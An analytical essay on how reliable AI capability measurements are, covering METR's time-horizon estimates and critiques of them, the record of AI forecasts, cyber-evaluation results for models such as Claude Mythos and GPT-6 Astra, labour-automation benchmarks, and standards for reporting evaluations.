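METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly drawing a random sample of its tasks and refitting the curve. The interval is wide mainly because the estimate depends so much on which long tasks are in the test.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The two models' intervals overlap considerably, but both models took the same test, so a direct comparison is somewhat more reliable than the overlap suggests.

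In March 2026 METR published an analysis of how much its choices affected the results. It had just fixed a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to about a quarter. Other reasonable choices would have lowered the horizons further.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Fit a different kind of curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, mostly within 5–10% for other models |
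| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |

Failing easy tasks can also raise a model's score under this method. Suppose a model solves two thirds of four-hour tasks and 98.5% of 7.5-minute tasks. A curve through those two points reaches 50% at eight hours. If the model had solved 99.9% of the short tasks, the curve would be steeper and reach 50% at 5.9 hours. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

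At least one correction raises the figures instead of lowering them. METR ignores people's failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

### What the number doesn't mean

Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original paper, thinks many people overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. METR published his list of misreadings in January 2026. He wrote that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

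A five-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people five hours. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would, so the figure doesn't mean that it works alone for five hours. Nor does it mean that someone can hand over any five-hour job, since some jobs are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again often doesn't help.

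The 80% horizons in the original paper were about a fifth as long as the 50% horizons. Kwa says METR can't measure a 99% horizon, because that would require about 300 very different tasks of each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

The figures also apply mainly to software. Horizons for mathematics are similar, but those for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. He warned that doubling the horizon doesn't double how much work AI can automate. A model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take a person longer to fix.

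Kwa still defended the long-run trend, because errors in individual points hardly affect it. METR estimated a horizon of about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet six years later. That is a 1,500-fold increase, or one doubling every 6.8 months. If the Claude estimate were off by a factor of two in either direction, the doubling time would still be between 6.2 and 7.5 months.

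The same error matters much more over a single year. If the horizon appears to double three times in a year, a factor-of-two error at one end means the real number of doublings could be two or four, so the doubling time could be anywhere from three to six months.

### The dispute over the human times

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that even the trend is unreliable. Witkin first objects that the tasks are unrealistic because a computer can score them, they involve no other people, and few of them penalize a single mistake. METR rated its tasks for "messiness", and no model in the original paper solved more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the main result.

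His more serious objection is to the human completion times. For the 97 tasks in the middle of the range, METR had 286 successful attempts, about three per task. It found the testers mostly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly, although it also offered bonuses for speed. On problems from METR's own code, the people who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times as fast as the hired testers.

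METR agrees that its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer who doesn't know the project.

If METR had overestimated every task time by the same factor, the time horizon would still double every seven months, but models would reach any given horizon later than the graph suggests. A factor of 5 to 18 is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or a delay of 16 to 29 months.

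Witkin replies that the errors are unlikely to be equal, because knowing a project probably saves more time on long tasks than on short ones. Over the whole graph, this would change the doubling time only moderately. The longest tasks in the original paper are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. If METR had overestimated the longest ones six times as much as the shortest, with the error growing steadily in between, the true doubling time would be nearly nine months instead of seven.

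But the recent trend depends almost entirely on long tasks, and most of those have estimated rather than measured times. Suppose METR is right about one-hour tasks but its eight-hour tasks really take four. Three apparent doublings would then be two, and an apparent doubling time of four months would really be six months. The error could also go the other way. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to better testers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this with the public data.

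Witkin also correctly notes that METR's confidence intervals leave out uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, but including it changes less than he expected. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the intervals for individual models became 14% wider, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

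Lastly, he worries that models may have memorised answers, since he found that up to two thirds of the tasks in the middle of the range might have leaked in some form. Most models did about as well when METR tested them without the public tasks, which partly answers this concern. Opus 4.6 was the exception, but Anthropic said it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks.

Witkin's conclusion that the graph "cannot be saved" seems too strong. His evidence gives good reason to distrust the hours on the vertical axis and some reason to distrust the recent doubling time, but the errors would have to be much larger to account for a 1,500-fold increase.

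### Do other tests show the same trend?

METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, though the horizons were very different. Estimates from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, gave a doubling time of about five months and horizons almost four times as long as METR's. SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance programming jobs, didn't fit the pattern. OpenAI found that the price of a job didn't predict whether a model could do it, even though expensive jobs should generally take longer. Kwa said he still didn't know why.

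These tests aren't fully independent of METR's. They measure many of the same models, and most use tasks that a computer can check. Developers train models on this kind of task because automatic checking makes it easy to reward success, so all the tests could overstate progress on ordinary work in the same way. They are better evidence of rapid progress on checkable tasks than of rapid progress on ordinary work.

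Growth in AI ability may also look exponential only because of the units used to measure it. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing scale of AI ability has equal steps, so claims about how fast ability is growing have little meaning. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found uneven steps in a reanalysis of METR's results for 26 models. For AI, tasks that take people half an hour are barely harder than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

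Some of the growth in the graph before 2025 was therefore easier to achieve than it looked. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past this stretch, so the stretch can't explain the growth since then.

### How the graph entered forecasts

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. Its forecast assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would come faster than the last, with the 80% horizon reaching about four hours by the end of 2025. When METR reported an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) called it strong evidence against the scenario's curve. The commenter was right about that curve, since even Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of only a little over an hour in February 2026.

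The researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, also used the graph to rule out very fast progress. He had thought models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. They hadn't, although the doubling time had fallen to about 135 days in 2025, from 210 historically. So the graph has lowered some people's expectations of fast progress as well as raising alarm.

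The AI Futures Project later built a more detailed model, which also relies on METR's data. Kwa reports that changing one parameter, which controls how much harder or easier each doubling is than the one before, can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. As a simplified example, suppose the horizon is now five hours and the next doubling takes four months. Ten doublings would bring the horizon to about 5,000 hours, or roughly two and a half years of full-time work, but when that happens depends on whether later doublings take more or less time than the first.

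| Time each doubling takes | First 3 doublings | First 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less than the one before | 10.8 months | 26 months |
| The same as the one before | 12 months | 40 months |
| 10% more than the one before | 13.2 months | 64 months |

In the top row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 40 months. But after a year, the three rows differ by only a month or so. A factor-of-two error in a single horizon is equivalent to four months of progress, so a year of measurements would hardly be enough to distinguish the rows. Any precise date from such a model depends mostly on a guess about this parameter.

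The graph has also reached officials and the public. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer on AI policy, calls it a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that the latest results had turned the mood "from feverish to panicked". It also said that AI was getting "twice as good" about every seven months. Kwa had warned against this misreading of a doubling a month earlier.

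An official who reads a timeline forecast, a safety report and a news story could easily count the same graph as three separate pieces of evidence. But the graph has also attracted much further research. METR publishes its code and data, which allowed Fithian and ErnestScribbler to redo the analysis, and nothing suggests that the graph's fame has stopped people from looking for faults in it.

### Running out of long tasks

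In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, and the long-run doubling time was 196 days, still between six and seven months. But in February METR reported that even the larger set was nearly too easy for current models. The set had no tasks longer than 30 hours and, by Cotra's count, only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those 19 at least some of the time.

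Suppose one model has a horizon of 40 hours and another has 80. If success falls off as in the first example, they would solve 67% and 80% of 20-hour tasks. On 20 such tasks, that is about 13 successes and 16, and the difference could easily be due to chance. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Longer tasks are expensive to create, and what they measure is less clear. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Cotra points out that most month-long software projects also break down into smaller pieces. If a model can do those pieces reliably and keep track of the plan, it might finish projects far longer than its measured horizon. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a big project well is itself hard.

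On 20 November, METR released a new version with much longer tasks and described the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

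METR already relies on other evidence to judge the newest models. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, it based its conclusions about checkable tasks mainly on one difficult machine-learning task and on information from Anthropic.

### Overconfident about the number, too cautious about the speed

Nobody has surveyed how precisely readers thought METR had measured each horizon, but the reaction to Opus 4.6 suggests that many were overconfident. The estimate that alarmed people in February had an interval whose upper end was more than ten times its lower end, and METR lowered the estimate a week after the Coast FM story. News reports have also confused the trends. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in the original graph as four months, when it was seven.

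The trend has a much better record as a guide to the speed of progress. The table compares several forecasts with the reported result, treating a working week as a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

| Forecast | Expected 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 50 minutes in February 2025, doubling every 7 months | About 7 hours in November 2026 |
| The same start, doubling every 4 months | About 32 hours in November 2026 |
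| Cotra's median in January 2026 | 24 hours at the end of 2026 |
| Cotra's guess in March 2026 | Over 100 hours at the end of 2026 |
| Reported in November 2026 | About 40 hours |

The graph was right about the direction, but someone who extrapolated the main trend in 2025 would have expected much slower progress than followed. The 40-hour figure would have to be about six times too high for the seven-month trend to have been correct. An error of that size isn't impossible when most of the human times are estimates, but in February Opus 4.6 had already done well on tasks over eight hours.

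People who took the latest jumps seriously formed more accurate beliefs. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* suggested that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold historically, while some readers suspected measurement noise. But Cotra's revised guess may turn out too high, so reacting strongly to a single jump can also be a mistake.

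Kwa had considered the forecast that models would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) in 2030 one of the paper's most important results. Reaching that horizon from 40 hours takes about two more doublings. Models would get there in mid-2027 at the current rate, and around the start of 2028 even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months.

For work that needs judgement, the graph could mislead people in the opposite direction. METR's November update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. Models were still improving at this task. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas all models had been clearly below it a year earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from her employer, the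 research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

The writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure this gap using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Faisal gives the resulting 80% horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Forecasters had extrapolated horizons 33 and 41 times as long from METR's graph and other benchmark scores.

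Some of that gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, as Naam's critics argued. The model in the first worked example had an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. If 10% of its tasks were impossible, it would have to solve 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its horizon would fall to 15 minutes. With 15% impossible, the horizon would fall to 7.5 minutes, and with 20% impossible, the model could not reach 80% at any task length. But impossible tasks could explain a 33-fold gap only if they made up more than 19% of the total, so much of the gap probably comes from real work being harder than METR's original tasks.

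## Whether published results have moved beliefs towards the truth

People also expected too little progress on measures other than METR's graph. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, with what had happened since. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were the main group that expected too much. Todd calls their error small, although he suggests that what they expected within six months typically took between six and 18 months.

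| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% at the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% at the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours at the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
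| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024) | Autumn 2026 |

If most people initially underestimated the risk, alarming results probably moved their estimates towards the truth. In the earlier example of five experts whose average was too low, a published estimate that was much too high made the group more accurate, while one that was slightly too low made it less accurate. The same could have happened here, with even exaggerated results making beliefs more accurate and sound but reassuring results making them less so.

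### How much the choice of questions matters

Todd mostly scored questions that he had forecast himself. Some came from an article he wrote in March 2025 about whether AI could match humans at most work by 2030, and others from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Many of the questions concern benchmark scores and revenue, which have grown very fast. He and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. His $225 billion forecast for revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

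A different choice of questions gives nearly the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website, grades what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by September, only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The misses included predictions that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

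These two records are compatible because prominent predictions tend to be extreme. A list of them will include many that were too bold, even when the typical forecaster was too cautious. Todd's list better reflects what most informed people believed.

The six errors in the table are still weaker evidence than they look. If AI progresses faster than expected, it will beat forecasts for mathematics, programming and revenue together. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the six provide only as much evidence as about 1.7 independent ones. Forecasters may have made one big mistake about the pace of AI in 2025 and 2026, which wouldn't tell us whether they will make it again in 2027.

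### Whether following trends helped

Someone who relied on published trends still had to choose which trend to use. In August 2025 the best 80% time horizon was about 25 minutes. By the end of 2026 it would have reached a little over two hours at the historical rate of doubling, or almost six at the faster rate seen during 2025. Most forecasters predicted three hours, which models reached eight months early. Todd predicted six, and in October that seemed on track.

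He did worse where he hedged. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress then stayed on the new trend, but hedging was reasonable given the uncertainty at the time.

*AI 2027*, the scenario that assumed accelerating progress, was one of the most accurate forecasts Todd looked at. He reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. But it underestimated revenue, forecasting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

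Another comparison comes from forecasting, where AI systems now compete with people. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who extrapolate trend lines had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) writes that he now thinks the best language models are close to competing with the best people. A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't, and had doubted that they were the right tool.

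The latest results mostly support the trend-followers. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. But four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual AI system.

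People who put most weight on recent trends seem to have done better than people who expected progress to slow down. But nobody randomly assigned forecasters to see the trends, and nearly all of them could see the same graphs. The accurate forecasters may have differed in other ways, such as knowing more about AI.

### Claude Mythos and the charge of hype

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a group of companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could secure important software. Anthropic (2026) said it believed the model's capabilities "could reshape cybersecurity". In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that one of the company's main reasons for caution was a "step-change" in the model's ability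 to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of a weakness in software.

Outsiders could check only part of this. At the end of April, SingerLewak's *Anthropic's Mythos Preview* (2026) noted that many of the weaknesses the model had found were still secret, to give software makers the usual time to fix them. That was a good reason for secrecy, but it meant most people had only Anthropic's decision and an incomplete account of the evidence to judge by.

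People drew very different conclusions. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged policymakers to treat the model and the trend it belonged to as a national security risk that required urgent action. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. The law firm Stephenson Harwood writes that governments wanted independent verification, and that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was well placed to provide it because it had run the same kinds of test on AI models since 2023.

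AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model solved 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. But the simulated network had no active defenders, so AISI couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

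Both sides could find support in AISI's result. Tom Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, emphasised the open question and wrote that the jury was still out on a "much-hyped" model. That fairly described what AISI had found about well-defended networks. But a reader could still have been too reassured, because a test without defenders provides no evidence that defenders would win.

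In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared the sceptics' arguments with the public evidence. One argument was that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos and hadn't caused a catastrophe. Epoch found that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and that others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. After combining about 15 benchmarks, it estimated that the version Anthropic gave to its partners was seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, with a 90% interval from three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

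The sceptics had a stronger case about finding weaknesses. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 142% more serious weaknesses in April than their 2025 level, and 262% more in May, but Project Glasswing also paid for a great deal of searching, with up to $100 million in credits. Mythos Preview found only one minor weakness in curl, which is heavily checked software, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked better than earlier tools. Epoch concluded that the model was very good at finding weaknesses, but that earlier models had been too.

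So both sides had been partly right, but they had been arguing about different abilities and even different versions of the model. Epoch's index includes results from both AISI's and Anthropic's tests, so it isn't independent of either. It was mainly useful for finding out why people disagreed.

### What later cyber tests found

| Month in 2026 | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones, a weakly defended network | Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts |
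| May | The Last Ones | A newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower, AISI's other simulated network | The newer version finished 3 of 10; no model had finished it before |
| September | Hard challenges from the testing company Irregular | GPT-6 Astra solved 39%, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 17% |
| December | Zero Energy, a hardened network | GPT-6 Astra finished all 11 completed runs, GPT-6.2 Astra all 12, and GPT-5.6 Sol none |

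Some steps in this table are weak evidence by themselves. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported the May results as a sign of new capabilities. But on The Last Ones alone, two equally capable versions would differ by three or more successes in ten attempts about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result was better evidence. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found large improvements at every level except Elite, the hardest, where neither OpenAI model solved anything.

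OpenAI was worried before these outside tests appeared. It delayed Astra in August because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

The December result came closest to answering the question that AISI had left open in April. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network had stronger security and that nobody had planted a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that AISI spent five months building it and that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. Even AISI, which ran the tests, had underestimated progress. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

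The result has limits too. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The result is also evidence about OpenAI's models of late 2026, and doesn't show that Mythos Preview could have done the same in April.

Later evidence about capability clearly favoured the people who took the April announcement seriously. Anyone who dismissed it as marketing would have been badly prepared for December. On harm, however, Martin (2026) reported in September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since an intelligence warning in June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

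If there have been fewer attacks than the warnings suggested, the alarm may have been excessive, because a lack of hacking ability wasn't what held most criminals back. The alarm may also have worked, since developers restricted their models and companies repaired weaknesses that attackers might otherwise have used. Or attackers may need more time. A count of attacks can't separate these explanations, because the published warnings themselves changed the risk of attacks.

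### Two reassuring results that aged quickly

In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* presented this result as a "reality check" for people who thought AI was about to take over remote work.

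Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* that the best score had risen to about 16% by early July 2026. In November, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and reported scores of 41.3% for that model and about 21% for two other leading models.

Part of the July increase came from better testing. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes giving the newer models stronger software tools, larger budgets and a second agent to criticise their work. Weak elicitation may therefore have lowered the 2.5% figure, although the centre didn't measure by how much.

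Todd admits that he used to misread low scores like this one. When scores grow by a constant percentage, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. The Remote Labor Index went from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months. Adding the same number of points each month would have given a forecast of about 22% for November, while assuming the same percentage growth would have given about 40%, which is very close to the top score. Growth at a constant percentage can't continue for long, since no score can exceed 100%.

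The 41.3% score could now mislead people in the other direction. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job. The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge. The AI judge ranked the models well but gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.3%. A cheaper version of the test could therefore have caused a false alarm.

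The other reassuring result came from METR, which asked 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. In July 2025 it reported that tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought AI had made them faster.

In August 2025, METR began a larger experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

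| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considered the new data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks because they might have to do them unaided. This can make the measured saving too low. Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI halves the time on half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If she holds back half of the tasks that AI speeds up, only a third of those she submits will benefit, and the measured saving drops to 17%. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up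 by then, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

Some readers missed these caveats. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, had to correct posts claiming that the follow-up showed an 18% productivity boost. The research had first been too reassuring about AI's limits, and people then used it to make overconfident claims about AI's benefits.

### How long the old figures lasted

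Nobody appears to have counted how often people cited either result after it was out of date, as Leung and colleagues did for the letter about opioids, but a few examples show that it happened or nearly happened. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) told managers that the best score on the Remote Labor Index in mid-2026 was 4.17%. That was still the leading published score, but more capable models were already available, and the figure was obsolete within weeks. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* recalled that the original slowdown finding had been "all over the place", but came across METR's February update only some time after it appeared.

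The two results also aged differently. Newer models had passed 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index by early 2026, but the conclusion that AI failed at nearly all the projects remained true until the summer. The slowdown had probably ended for many developers by late 2025, several months before METR could publish any evidence of that, so even readers who cited the latest study would have been out of date.

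Famous results can also affect how people interpret their own experience. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, which METR thinks may be because they remembered that people tend to overestimate AI's help. This might have made their estimates more accurate or led them to discount real improvements, and we can't tell which from the survey.

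### Beliefs that nobody can score

The forecasting record shows that people underestimated AI progress, but it doesn't show that published results improved their forecasts, because nobody can observe what they would have believed without those results. Forecasters might have been even further behind without METR's graph, or some might have paid more attention to their own use of the models and noticed the improvement sooner. The closest thing to a measurement is the survey about the novice trial in biology, in which the published result corrected forecasters' estimates downwards. Greater alarm made beliefs about cyber security more accurate, but it wouldn't have done so in the biology case.

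Capability forecasts are also easier to check than risk forecasts. Anyone can confirm that a forecaster who said 94% for FrontierMath was right. The chance of a catastrophe depends on attackers and defences as well as capabilities, and being right about benchmarks is only weak evidence of good judgement about those other factors. Todd's superforecasters could have greatly underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve and still been roughly right about the risk of an epidemic.

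In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Cyber chief* (2026) that the country would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The forecast can be checked in late 2028. But if the warning persuades companies to strengthen their systems and no attack occurs, the forecast will look wrong even though publishing it was useful.

### What withholding would cost

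METR considered playing down the slowdown. METR (2025) explains that its researchers expected people to overgeneralise the result, and that many of the researchers believed AI was improving quickly. They thought about leading with the finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps, which was statistically stronger and more likely to apply elsewhere. They reported the slowdown prominently because they might have been wrong about AI, in which case hiding evidence against their own view would have misled everyone else too.

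This argument applies to anyone who chooses which results to publish. Suppose an institute runs ten trials of a tool that makes no difference, and by chance five favour the tool and five count against it. Each result favours one side by 3 to 2, so the ten cancel out. If the institute believes the tool works and withholds the five unfavourable results because readers might misunderstand them, the five it publishes will together appear to favour the tool by about 7.6 to 1. Every published trial would be accurate, and the institute could have acted in good faith.

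Withholding results also prevents others from finding mistakes. Epoch could work out why experts disagreed about Mythos Preview because AISI and others had published scores for particular versions of the model. After METR released the data from its second experiment, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) used them to estimate speed-ups of 5% to 25%, depending on the context. If METR had kept the first trial private, developers would have had little evidence except their own sense of how much AI was helping, which the trial had found to be unreliable.

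## Reporting practices that keep uncertainty visible

Evaluators who worry about how people will react to a result should usually publish it anyway and present it better, because withholding it has serious drawbacks. They can also change who gives an opinion first and what outsiders can check. Experiments, mostly from outside AI, support some of these practices. Support for the others comes from the models of herding and a few examples.

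### A reporting standard for biology tests

Readers can't tell what a score means unless they know how the evaluators got it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard with 28 criteria for what developers should disclose about question benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. The researchers consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, non-profits and AI companies to develop it.

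| Subject | Number of criteria | Examples of what a report should include |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to threats | 3 | The kind of attacker the test is about, the scores that would rule a dangerous ability in or out, a sample question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions, who graded the answers, how often graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and time limits |
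| Performance | 3 | Average or best scores, a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs |
| Comparison | 5 | How human experts did, who they were, how much time they had |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion, expected progress, disagreements among staff |

Each criterion earns one point, half a point or nothing. For example, a developer earns half a point for uncertainty by reporting a confidence interval or a similar measure, and a full point by also reporting how many times the evaluators ran the test. The information has to be in the model's own report, even if the benchmark's creators have published it elsewhere. This requirement should help keep caveats from getting lost between documents.

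STREAM grades only the description of a test, so an honest account of a bad test could get full marks. Meeting its criteria seems to take modest extra work, since McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many of them.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any benchmark, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19.

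Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, so developers could improve a good deal by copying one another. No report met the other seven. Every report lacked sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a concrete account of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion.

All three scorers helped write STREAM, and the scoring takes some judgement, although they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time and that the companies had written before the standard existed, so the scores are a poor guide to reports published since.

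A missing detail can mislead readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test with one correct option per question, so a reader could easily have concluded that progress had stalled. When SecureBio ran the harder version, in which a model has to find every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, and Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the rest. However, the experts took the harder version of the virology test and Gemini took the easier one, so their scores on that test are not directly comparable.

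*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much broader audit, collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers could not check it against another party's result. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold about half the time. That rate may exaggerate how unreliable scores are, since people are probably more likely to retest a result they doubt.

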